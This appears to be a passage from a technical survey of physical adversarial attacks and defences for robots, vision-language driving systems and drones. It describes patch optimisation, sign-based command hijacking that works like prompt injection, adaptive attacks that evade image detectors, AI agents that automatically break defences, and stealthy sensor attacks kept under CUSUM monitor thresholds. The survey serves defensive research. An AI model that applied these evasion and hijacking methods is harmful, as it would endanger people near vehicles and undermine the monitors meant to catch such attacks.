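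An attacker who has access to the model's parameters can use its gradients to adjust the patch. An attacker who doesn't can estimate the gradient by querying the model and observing only the movements it outputs. At the default setting, this took 204,800 queries per patch. An attacker could send that many queries to a copy of the model, but could hardly send them to a robot at work.

Both versions disrupted OpenVLA in simulation. It failed in 23.5% of attempts with no patch, 39.5% with the unaltered starting picture, 86% with the query-based patch and 100% with the gradient-based one. Han and colleagues also measured the share of steps in which the robot made the movement the attacker had chosen. This rose from 25% without a patch to 67% with the query-based patch and 82% with the gradient-based one. They conclude that the optimised pattern, rather than the mere presence of a patch, caused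 the robot to freeze. But they compared these shares only with runs that had no patch, and a robot confused by an ordinary picture might also stop more often.

Han and colleagues demonstrated a printed patch on a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch entered the camera's view, resumed when the researchers took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. The repeated change makes a coincidence unlikely, but the researchers do not report how many such trials they ran. Liu and colleagues also report that their printed patches disrupted a real arm, but they do not give success rates in the main paper.

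### Driving systems that answer in words

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. The model describes the road and recommends an action, such as braking. The description might serve as a check on the action, much as a list of detected objects would.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked three of these systems in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scenario, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and a one-square-metre patch in a bus shelter's advertising panel was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, a patch on a billboard was meant to make a car on a highway turn right into a concrete barrier. The attack used only queries to the model, about 6,000 per patch. For each query,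 a text encoder compared the model's answer with a sentence the attacker wanted, and the attack changed the patch to bring the two closer in meaning.

| System | Unsafe advice, no patch | Crossing, with patch | Highway, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% |

Each attempt is a single frame, with frames taken every half second. The unsafe advice lasted for six to eight frames in a row on average, long enough to defeat a filter that requires the same advice from several frames. These run lengths are somewhat doubtful, because a car at 85 km/h covers the 80 metres over which the billboard is visible in 3.4 seconds, or about seven frames. LeapVAD's average run of 7.8 frames on the highway is therefore possible only if the car slowed down. The study counted recommendations rather than collisions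 and did not test an ordinary advertisement in place of the patch.

The models' descriptions were a poor check on their advice. Dolphins' descriptions included the pedestrian in 92% of frames without the patch and 21% with it, so its description and advice were usually both wrong. With the patch, LeapVAD's descriptions still included the pedestrian in 48% of frames, but it recommended accelerating in 68%. It therefore described a pedestrian on the crossing and recommended accelerating in at least 16% of frames.

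General-purpose commercial models are harder to attack with a patch, at least without queries. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) computed patches on openly available image encoders and pasted them into 992 street photographs, in places where someone could plausibly put up a poster. The patches were meant to make a model respond as if there were a stop sign, and they succeeded on 40.3% of the photographs with GPT-4o, 26.1% with GPT-4.1 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4, all of which now have successors. Two earlier patch methods stayed below 2% on all three models. Each photograph was tested separately, with no car in motion, so these rates do not indicate how often a vehicle would stop.

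### Signs that a model obeys

A simpler way to attack a model that can read is to show it a sign telling it what to do. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) call this command hijacking in *CHAI*. It is a form of prompt injection, in which a language model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The model reads the sign correctly, as a person could, but is wrong to follow it.

Wording alone is often not enough. In one test, a driving system based on GPT-4o came to a crossing with pedestrians on it. It stopped despite a sign that said "Go Onward" and another that said "Proceed". When the researchers changed the colours of the second sign and kept the word, the system drove on. CHAI therefore searches for the text v and the appearance θ (colour, font, size and position) together:

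maximise over v and θ: the share of images I for which f(p, g(I, v, θ)) = y

Here g adds the sign to the image, p is the system's own written instructions, f is the model and y is the output the attacker wants. As with printed patches, the search covers many images of a scene. It needs only the model's outputs, but Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows p, which may have leaked or appeared in product documentation.

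The highest success rates were 95.5% against a system that searches for objects from a drone, 81.8% against the driving system and 72.8% against a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing. The attack succeeded in at least 87% of attempts on a real robotic vehicle. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. A defence against computed patterns would give little protection, because the sign contains ordinary writing and the model has to read real road signs to drive. The model would have to distinguish writing that describes the scene, or has legal force on the road, from writing that anyone might have put there.

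### Drones that come too close

Camera drones that follow a person still use a tracker, but there is little else between it and the motors. The drone estimates distance from the person's height in the image and flies to keep that height constant. If a pattern makes the tracker draw its box at half the person's actual height in the image, the drone has to halve its distance to the person to bring the box back to the set size.

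Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, exploited this weakness in an attack called FlyTrap. The person being followed opens an umbrella printed with a computed pattern, which makes the tracker's box shrink. As the drone approaches, the umbrella fills more of the picture, so the pattern has to keep the box too small at each new distance, much as the road patch had to work from each position it steered the car into. The researchers demonstrated the attack on real drones, including commercial models from DJI and HoverAir. The attack can draw a drone close enough for someone to catch it in a net, or make it crash.

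## Detecting a manipulated input by inspecting the input

If a model can't resist manipulated inputs, its developers can still try to detect them. An input detector checks each picture for signs of tampering. If it finds any, a car or robot can discard the picture, erase the suspicious part or hand control to a person.

Detecting an altered picture looks easier than classifying it correctly, because the detector does not have to work out what the picture really shows. But it can still miss an attack or raise a false alarm on a natural picture. Both error rates matter, because a detector could catch every attack by flagging every picture.

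### The signals that detectors rely on

Many detectors measure how typical an input is. One early method used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much a set of images varies along them. Adversarial versions of handwritten digits varied far more along the lowest-ranked directions than natural digits did. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced this difference to the borders of the images, where pixels in the natural digits are almost always zero and attacks make them slightly brighter. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

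Other detectors run statistical tests on activations, the values computed inside the network. They assume that an altered stop sign labelled "speed limit" will produce activations unlike those of real speed limit signs. In 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, however, the adversarial example looked more typical of its new label than the original photograph looked of its own label. This result would be expected under the features account of Ilyas and colleagues.

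A different approach compares the model's outputs before and after a small disturbance. A computed change may depend on exact pixel values, so blurring can destroy it and leave the real object recognisable. In a related method, the defender runs the network 30 times, switching off random parts of it each time (a technique called dropout), and measures how much the output varies:

U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

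Here F(x) is the list of probabilities from one run. If two runs give (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so U is 0.5. If the runs agree, U is zero. The detector raises an alarm when U passes a threshold.

A defender can also train a second network to distinguish natural from adversarial examples. On digits, such networks caught about 98% of adversarial examples when the attacker did not take the detector into account. On CIFAR-10, they caught 70% but also wrongly flagged 40% of natural photographs.

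Defences that look for patches have a more visible target. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven patch defences and describes several ways to find a patch. Some defences look for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, pixel values that are unusually hard to predict (high entropy), or regions that activate the network's features abnormally strongly. Others train a network to outline patches, or use an image generator to find regions that do not fit the distribution of ordinary pictures.

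Unusual attention is another possible signal, because a patch may draw a transformer's attention to one small region. The detector in *AtPatch* (2026) missed at most 0.6% of abnormal attention maps and raised false alarms on 2% to 9.9% of normal ones. It is designed for backdoors and biased models, so these rates do not measure how well it would find an evasion patch.

### Adding the detector to the attacker's objective

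Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. They first used their own 2016 attack, assuming an attacker who does not know that the detector exists. Even under this assumption, six of the detectors were much weaker than their developers had believed. One detector that caught 99% of simpler attacks caught 81% of Carlini and Wagner's, while raising false alarms on 28% of natural images.

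They then assumed an attacker who knows the detector and its parameters. An attack designed in this way is an adaptive attack. It adds a term for the detector to the original objective:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′) )

The term ℓ falls as the model's output moves towards the wrong label, and ℓ_D falls as the detector's output moves towards "natural". The attacker searches for a picture that the model mislabels and the detector classifies as natural.

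For detectors that are themselves networks, Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into a single classifier with one extra label, "adversarial". The ordinary labels keep their scores from the model. The extra label's score is

(Z_D(x) + 1) · (highest score among the ordinary labels)

where Z_D is above zero when the detector raises an alarm. Suppose "speed limit" has the highest ordinary score, 10. If Z_D is 0.3, "adversarial" scores 13 and wins. If the attacker lowers Z_D to −0.2, "adversarial" scores 8 and "speed limit" wins. The attacker can now run the 2016 attack on the merged classifier without altering it, because any picture that it labels "speed limit" has also passed the detector.

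The table compares the two attackers. The last two columns give the average change, in the L2 norm, that the attack needed without and with the detector.

| Detector and pictures | Share caught if the attacker ignores it | Change without detector | Change with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label for attacks, digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network, digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers, photographs | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
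| Blur, digits | 80% | 2.05 | no increase |
| Dropout, digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Blurring failed completely because averaging neighbouring pixels amounts to adding another layer to the network, and the attacker can compute gradients through it. Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple pictures. The attacker did not need the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one detector on different data, attacked the copy, and evaded the original in 98% of attempts.

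The dropout detector was the hardest to defeat. Carlini and Wagner first merged it with the classifier as before, but it still caught 60% of the altered inputs. The variation U gave the search a poor gradient, so they dropped it and looked for a change that produced the wrong label in many randomly thinned networks at once, which also makes the outputs agree. This succeeded in 98% of attempts. The first attack alone would have made the detector seem fairly secure, which shows that a failed attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. The defence did force larger changes, about five times as large on photographs, but people still could not notice them.

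### Why strong detection would imply strong classification

The defeat of ten detectors does not rule out that another might work. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt it by proving that a robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier.

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x itself correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. The classifier built from it works as follows on an input x̂ that an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2:

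1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may come across some other image x′ first, but that image cannot be far from the original:

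d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Since the detector never gives a wrong label within ε of x, the label of x′ must be correct. The new classifier therefore resists every change up to ε/2. For example, a detector that withstands changes of 8 brightness levels gives a classifier that withstands changes of 4. By the same argument, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

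Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims published for 14 detectors. In 12 cases, the claim implied a classifier more robust than any that researchers had built. The table shows four claims for CIFAR-10 with L-infinity budgets, next to the best classifier known at the time for half the budget.

| Detector's budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
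| 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

Only the claim in the second row is modest enough to believe without further evidence. None of the papers behind the 12 strong claims mentioned a breakthrough in classification. Most tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and later adaptive attacks broke many of them.

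The classifier in the proof is far too slow to use. Searching within 4 brightness levels of a 32-by-32-pixel photograph means covering nine possible values for each of its 3,072 numbers, or more than 10²⁹⁰⁰ images. If a lack of computation is what prevents robust classification, the theorem therefore does not rule out a fast, robust detector, even though nobody can build a fast, robust classifier.

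Tramèr doubts that more computation would help. It would not remove the need for extra data that Schmidt and colleagues found. Training on CIFAR-10 already makes networks fully robust on the training images, so the difficulty is making them robust on new images. The slow classifier also needs no more training data than the detector did, and it uses its extra computation only when it is in use. But nobody has proved that computation doesn't help, and the theorem doesn't extend computational hardness results for classifiers, such as those in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, to detectors.

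Under the theorem, the option to reject inputs may still double the perturbation budget that a system can withstand. Results with mathematical guarantees come close to this doubling. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

The theorem does not cover printed patches, so the case against patch detectors rests on experiments. The proof adds two distances, which works only if the measure of distance obeys the triangle inequality, and patch size does not. If two copies of a picture each have a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, one in the top left corner and the other in the bottom right, each copy differs from the original by a patch of 2,500 pixels. But a single rectangular patch that turned one copy into the other would have to cover the whole picture, which is 173,056 pixels for a common detector input of 416 by 416.

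### Automating the adaptive attack

Each of Carlini and Wagner's attacks needed an expert to study the defence and design an objective for it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents can do this work alone. Their benchmark has 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as clear course exercises, and 51 defence implementations from published research code. Some of these are detectors, while others clean the input or train the model to resist attacks.

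In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) described how their agent worked. It receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to produce altered images within a set budget. The attack counts as a break if the defence's accuracy falls below half its normal level. The agent goes through four steps:

1. Write a program that runs the defended model on an image.
2. Make that program differentiable, so that it yields gradients.
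3. Try a one-step attack, to check that the gradients point in a useful direction.
4. Extend it to an attack with many steps.

In the final results, the strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. An agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%, and one using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%. The agent with the newer model broke more than twice as many real defences, although the two did almost equally well on the exercises.

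The unbroken defences are not necessarily secure. In the earlier version, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 real implementations, and on 20 of those it never got past step 1. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. An attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. All of these models now have successors, so agents can probably break more defences today than these scores suggest, and defences that are secure only because nobody has made the effort to attack them will not stay secure for long.

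### Finding printed patches

Zheng and colleagues carried out the broadest test of patch finders on object detectors. They applied 94 patches to pictures of people and ran 11 object detectors on the results, with and without each defence. The patches came from white-box attacks on the object detectors, but those in the main test were not designed to get past the defences. The table gives the average precision for detecting people, first the mean and then the value for the worst combination of patch and object detector.

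| Defence | Signal or method | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | |
| NutNet | image generator | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | regions whose content does not fit | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | network trained to find patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | abrupt pixel changes | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | network trained to find patches | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | network trained to outline patches | 60.9 | 20.6 |
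| Jedi | high entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | abnormally strong features | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | image generator | 56.2 | 12.0 |

All nine defences helped on average, and the best more than doubled the score. PAD was one of the most effective, but it is too slow for our car, which travels 400 metres in the 30 seconds or so that PAD takes to process a picture. NutNet was among the fastest as well as the most effective. In a separate test with up to two patches, the two certified defences in the comparison scored lower than the best of these finders.

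How precisely a defence located a patch was a poor predictor of whether the object detector would recover. NAPGuard outlined patches best, but attackers had the lowest success rate against NutNet. PAD tended to mark large areas around the patch. In photographs of printed patches, it often misidentified people as patches and erased them, which hid them from the detector just as the attacker intended.

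Patches that resemble ordinary pictures were the hardest to counter. Against the natural-looking patch that Hu and colleagues made in 2021, SAC brought no improvement and NAPGuard raised the score by 8 points, whereas NAPGuard raised it by 43 points against a more garish patch. This is partly because the natural-looking patch did less damage, leaving the score at 73 with little to regain. Zheng and colleagues found that both kinds of patch contain similar amounts of fine detail, which earlier work had assumed would reveal a patch. They think the natural-looking ones are missed because they are unlike the patches the finders were trained on.

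Training on more varied patches helped, but it did not reliably prepare finders for new types. After retraining on the benchmark's collection, SAC's score against one unfamiliar patch rose from 4 to 71, while Adyolo's rose only from 18 to 22.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured the same weakness with ten patch designs. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features of standard networks to tell patched pictures from clean ones. The best combination of network and classifier was right 99% of the time when tested on the patch used in training. On the other nine patches, the best combination was right 80% of the time for one collection of photographs and 77% for another. Ordinary image noise lowered accuracy by a further five or six percentage points. All ten designs came from earlier work, and none was designed to evade these classifiers.

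*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a patch detector designed mainly to run fast on small on-board computers. It cuts the picture into overlapping blocks and measures how much each block's pixel values reveal about those of its neighbours (their mutual information). Blocks containing a patch stand out, and the method simplifies the most unusual blocks until most of the patch's effect is gone. A well-known patch reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 79% to 3%, and the method brought it back to 69%.

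On a Jetson Orin, a computer made for robots and vehicles, this took 0.2 seconds per picture for classification and 0.78 seconds for finding people in larger pictures. At 20 frames a second, 16 new frames arrive in 0.78 seconds, and our car travels 10 metres. Processing several pictures at once raises the number handled per second, but each result still arrives late. The person-finding test also looks very small, because the reported scores of 14.28% under attack and 92.86% after repair match 2 and 13 out of 14. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they tested only existing patches that did not take it into account.

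Zheng and colleagues tested adaptive attacks and report that these can largely bypass the existing defences, though to very different degrees. SAC failed easily, and an attacker could get past LGS by making the patch smoother. PAD stayed largely effective, and DIFFender held up better than NutNet. They attribute these results to PAD's complex model and DIFFender's randomness. Both make useful gradients hard to compute. Dropout did too until Carlini and Wagner found a better objective, so this resistance may not last.

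Jedi and Zmask resisted adaptive attacks for a sounder reason. A patch that avoids high entropy or abnormally strong features also loses much of its power over the object detector. But these two defences were among the weakest against ordinary patches, so adaptive attacks had less protection to remove.

### A detector inside a robot's policy

In a vision-language-action model, a patch must change the model's internal activations to change the robot's movements, so a detector can inspect those activations instead of the input. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, trained a probe, a weighted sum of the activations in one early layer, to detect whether a patch was in view. When the probe flagged a patch, they weakened one internal feature that correlated with the patch's presence.

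They tested the method on 500 simulated tasks per condition, with a patch that appeared for three or ten intervals of ten frames each. The probe caught 82% of patched frames with three intervals and 85% with ten, with false alarms on 0.39% and 0.71% of clean frames. Despite these detection rates, the robot's success rate rose only from 26% to 32.4% with ten intervals, and from 46.8% to 49.2% with three, a difference small enough to be chance. When the patch stayed in view all the time, as a patch lying on a table normally would, the defence lowered the success rate from 12.4% to 9%.

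What the probe detected also depended on its training data. It caught only 6% of frames with a plain white square and 2% with a plain black one, but every frame with a square of random noise. The white and black squares may well be harmless, but an unoptimised picture of a robot gripper lowered success more than the computed patch did. To catch that picture, Horiba and colleagues had to train another probe, which raised false alarms on 9.45% of frames in one test. They report no adaptive attack on either probe, although each is a weighted sum, which is about the easiest kind of detector to add to an attacker's objective.

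### False alarms at 20 frames a second

A false-alarm rate that looks low in a table of results can still make a detector useless in a vehicle, because a camera produces so many frames. At 20 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of p per frame gives 20p false alarms per second.

| False alarms per frame | Average time between false alarms | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 seconds | 720 |
| 0.39% | 13 seconds | 281 |
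| 0.1% | 50 seconds | 72 |
| 0.0000014% | 1,000 hours | 0.001 |

The first row is the false-alarm rate at which Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to report how many attacks a detector catches, and the second is the robot probe's best false-alarm rate. Both would be too high if the car braked at every alarm. The car records 72 million frames in 1,000 hours, so to raise only one false alarm in that time, the detector would need a rate of about 1.4 in 100 million frames.

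Attacks are also rare, so most alarms are false. Suppose a car's detector checks 20 frames per second, and the car meets one attack in 1,000 hours of driving. If the attack lasts 45 frames and the detector flags 90% of them, it raises about 40 correct alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also raises 72,000 false ones over those 1,000 hours. Only about one alarm in 1,800 is then real, and a driver would soon learn to ignore them.

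To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets the stricter target of less than one false alarm in 1,000 hours, a developer would need about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm, or 216 million frames. Zheng and colleagues' whole collection of 94,000 pictures would make 78 minutes of video at the same frame rate.

### Waiting for several frames to agree

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alarm only when several frames in a row look suspicious. If errors in different frames were independent, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would wrongly flag two frames in a row about once in 14 hours and three in a row about once in 13,900 hours, so requiring three would be more than enough.

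Waiting for three flagged frames in a row adds only a tenth of a second, in which our car travels 1.3 metres, but it would let some attacks through. A detector that catches 82% of attacked frames flags three given frames in a row only 55% of the time. Over ten attacked frames, the chance of at least one run of three is 97%, so the rule would rarely miss a long attack. An attack that lasts two frames would never raise the alarm, which matters most for appearing attacks.

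All of this assumes that errors in different frames are independent, and in neighbouring frames they are far from it. In a twentieth of a second, our car moves 67 centimetres towards an object that may be 40 metres away, so the next picture is almost the same. If a striped shirt or a bright poster looks like a patch in one frame, it probably will in the next. PAD's tendency to mistake people for patches is an error of this type, because the person stays in view.

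If the overall rate is still 0.1% but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the false alarms come in bursts. On average, a burst lasts ten frames and one occurs every 500 seconds. The table shows the average time between false alarms under both assumptions.

| Frames that must agree | Independent errors | Errors that persist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 seconds | 8 minutes |
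| 2 | 14 hours | 9 minutes |
| 3 | 13,900 hours | 10 minutes |

Waiting for three frames now gains almost nothing. To reach one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the detector would have to wait for 86 consecutive frames, which takes more than four seconds. In that time the car would travel 57 metres, but it first detected the stop sign from 45 metres away. The 90% figure is invented, but in general extra frames help only as far as they bring new evidence. A different kind of evidence, such as whether an object moves as a real one would, can help more than checking the same pixels again.

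Missed attacks persist in the same way. A pattern that evades the detector at 20 metres will probably still evade it at 19. An attacker can also optimise a pattern for whole sequences, as MotionPatch does by penalising flicker. The 97% above is therefore too optimistic as well.

An attacker may also want to cause false alarms. Horiba and colleagues' robot probe flagged every frame containing random noise, so anyone could trigger it by leaving a printed square of noise in view, and requiring more frames to agree would not prevent this. The response to a false alarm can then harm the robot's performance. When the researchers weakened the chosen feature constantly, with no patch present, the robot's success rate fell from 54.4% to 35.2%.

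## Detecting an attack by watching the physical process

A monitor of the physical process relies on facts that hold with or without an attacker, so it doesn't need a description of what tampering looks like, as a detector that inspects images does. For example, a car cannot jump a metre sideways between two frames, and a tank cannot fill faster than water flows into it.

### The residual and the cumulative sum

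Such a monitor needs a model that predicts each measurement from earlier ones and from the commands sent to motors, valves or pumps. For a water tank, one equation is enough:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (Q_in − Q_out) / A

Here hₖ is the water level at second k, Q_in and Q_out are the inflow and outflow per second, and A is the area of the tank's base. If the base is 2 square metres and inflow exceeds outflow by 10 litres per second, the level should rise by 5 millimetres each second. For more complicated machines, engineers fit the model to recorded data.

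The residual is the difference between the reported measurement y and the prediction ŷ:

rₖ = yₖ − ŷₖ

The simplest test raises an alarm when |rₖ| exceeds a threshold τ. With several sensors, engineers often combine the residuals into one number, zₖ = rₖᵀ Σ⁻¹ rₖ, where Σ describes how much the residuals normally vary. If the sensors' errors are unrelated, a residual of 2 centimetres adds 4 to zₖ when the standard deviation of that sensor's residuals is 1 centimetre, and 0.25 when it is 4 centimetres.

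This test forgets each residual as soon as the next one arrives. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S₀ = 0, Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds τ, then resets S to zero. Engineers set the allowance δ slightly above the average size of an ordinary residual, so that S stays near zero in normal operation. Suppose δ is 2 millimetres and τ is 30 millimetres. If S starts at zero, a single residual of 20 millimetres raises it to 18, and S returns to zero if the next nine residuals are zero. A steady residual of 5 millimetres adds 3 at every step and sets off the alarm at the eleventh step.

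### Harm below the threshold

An attacker who knows the threshold can stay under it. Suppose a car measures its sideways position ten times a second, and a monitor predicts each position from the previous report and the steering. The monitor raises an alarm if any single residual exceeds 20 millimetres. At every step, an attack makes the car appear to have moved 5 millimetres further to the right than it has. The controller steers left to compensate, so the reported position stays in the middle of the lane while the real one moves left. Each prediction starts from the previous false report, so the residual stays at 5 millimetres. After ten seconds the car is half a metre off course and the monitor has raised no alarm. By the measure of Sato and colleagues, that is enough to leave the lane on a local road, but not on a highway.

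Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, worked out the most such an attacker can gain. Against the simple test, the attacker can add an error of τ at every step. Against CUSUM, the attacker can add τ + δ at the first step, which uses up the threshold, but only δ at each step after that. The table applies these limits to the car.

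| Test | Largest error per step | Hidden error after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Single residual, τ = 20 mm | 20 mm | 2 m |
| CUSUM, δ = 2 mm, τ = 30 mm | 32 mm once, then 2 mm | 23 cm |

These figures assume the attacker can set the reported position exactly, as a network intruder can. An attacker who fools a camera with a printed pattern has less control over the error and would have to leave a safety margin.

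Urbina and colleagues compare monitors by the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause, at a given average time between false alarms. A detection rate would not help here, because it is zero by definition for an attacker who stays undetected. Most of the earlier monitors they surveyed used the simple test, but CUSUM limited the damage better in nearly all their experiments.

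One experiment used a tank in a room-sized water-treatment plant. The pump stops filling the tank when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. The attacker reports a level that rises more slowly than the real one, and causes an overflow if the gap between them reaches 0.3 metres. The simple test prevented this only when its threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. CUSUM prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes.

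The quality of the monitor's model matters as much as its test. In another part of the plant, the attacker falsely reported that the water was too alkaline, so the plant kept adding acid. The acid damages filters and pipes once the pH falls below 5. An attacker could reach that level undetected in less than three minutes when the monitor used a linear model, but needed more than five when it used a detailed non-linear one.

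Urbina and colleagues also found that the controller can undo some hidden attacks on a pump or generator, because it keeps correcting until the reported value is right again. When the reported value is false, the correction causes the harm, as in the example of the car.

### How far theory can limit the damage

Other researchers calculate in advance how much damage a hidden attack can do. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) describes earlier work that determined the set of physical states such an attack can reach. If that set contains no dangerous state, an attacker cannot do serious harm without being detected. The paper itself evaluates CUSUM and the test on z by their false-alarm rates and by how much hidden attacks degrade the system's performance. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) warns that fixed limits,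 such as a maximum pressure, offer almost no protection, because the attacker can report a normal pressure while the real one rises.

The same work explains that engineers set the threshold for z according to how many false alarms they will accept. A plant that tolerates fewer false alarms therefore lets a hidden attacker cause larger deviations without triggering an alarm. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) makes the same point about CUSUM and adds that an attacker can delay the alarm by switching the attack on and off, because S falls during each pause.

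A monitor can also check the signs of the residuals, which normally fall on both sides of zero but are all the same when an attacker keeps pushing a car to the left. The method in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) checks for this pattern, which prevents a constant push to one side. The attacker's best remaining option is to keep the residual at the threshold as often as possible and make it slightly negative the rest of the time. If this check used only the signs, an attacker who alternated between 20 millimetres and just below zero would still gain almost 10 millimetres per step on average, half as much as before.

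A defender may also be able to act in ways that make a hidden attack detectable. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) studies this approach against an attacker who knows the machine's dynamics, its controller and the detection threshold. The defender's model relies on sensors that the attacker cannot reach, which a small robot with a single camera would not have.

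Most of this theory puts bounds on the error in the estimated state, which is only indirectly related to a crash. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (November 2026) still listed as a key challenge determining the conditions under which a perturbation degrades the behaviour of the whole closed loop.

### Drones and rovers pushed off course

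Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2020), in *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, tested hidden attacks on three real vehicles and several simulated ones. Their attacker could disturb sensors with sound or plant code in the vehicle's software libraries, which goes beyond evasion. But they exploited a weakness in the monitors that anyone able to shift a measurement gradually could also use.

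The monitors added up the residuals over a window of two to four seconds, then reset the total to zero. Their thresholds were high, with one published setting allowing an accumulated error of 91 degrees in a drone's sideways tilt within 2.6 seconds. Lower thresholds would have caused constant false alarms, because the models predicted the vehicles' behaviour poorly and wind, friction and sensor noise added to the ordinary error. An attacker could work out the threshold and the window from data on five to seven missions.

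False position and rotation readings then moved the vehicles 8 to 15 metres off course on missions of 35 to 50 metres. In a simulated flight of 5 kilometres, the error reached 160 metres, a much smaller share of the distance but enough to deliver a parcel to the wrong street. The attack caused about half as much deviation against a monitor that used CUSUM for the whole mission. In a simulation with an unusually tight threshold of 2.5 degrees, it moved a rover only 4 metres off course over 50 metres.

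The monitors were weakest when a drone changed from one manoeuvre to another. Even without an attack, their predictions were then off by up to 14 degrees, so a large false reading could go undetected. Attacks timed for landing crashed a 150-gram drone in four of five missions and a 2-kilogram one in four of ten. Dash and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for steady flight, take-off and landing.

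*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes the same weakness in detectors of false sensor signals on drones. These detectors respond well to a sudden jump but can go a long time without raising an alarm while an error grows slowly.

### Checking whether an object behaves like its label

Physical checks can also be applied to a camera's output. As a car drives towards a stop sign, the sign must grow in the image at a rate set by the car's speed. A sign that is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres should be 36 pixels wide at 33 metres. But it grows by only half a pixel per frame, which is less than the usual error of a detector's bounding box. Measuring the growth clearly takes about ten frames, or half a second, during which the car travels 6.7 metres.

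PercepGuard, a monitor by Man and colleagues, checks whether an object's movement matches its label. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes how it uses a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, to predict the object's type from the size and position of its bounding box over successive frames. If the camera's detector reports a pedestrian but the box moves like a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

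Checking whether a detected object moves plausibly can expose only some attacks. An attack that hides an object leaves no bounding box to check. A stop sign mislabelled as a speed limit sign still moves through the image as a speed limit sign would, and so does a false sign printed on a real board, because both are real objects.

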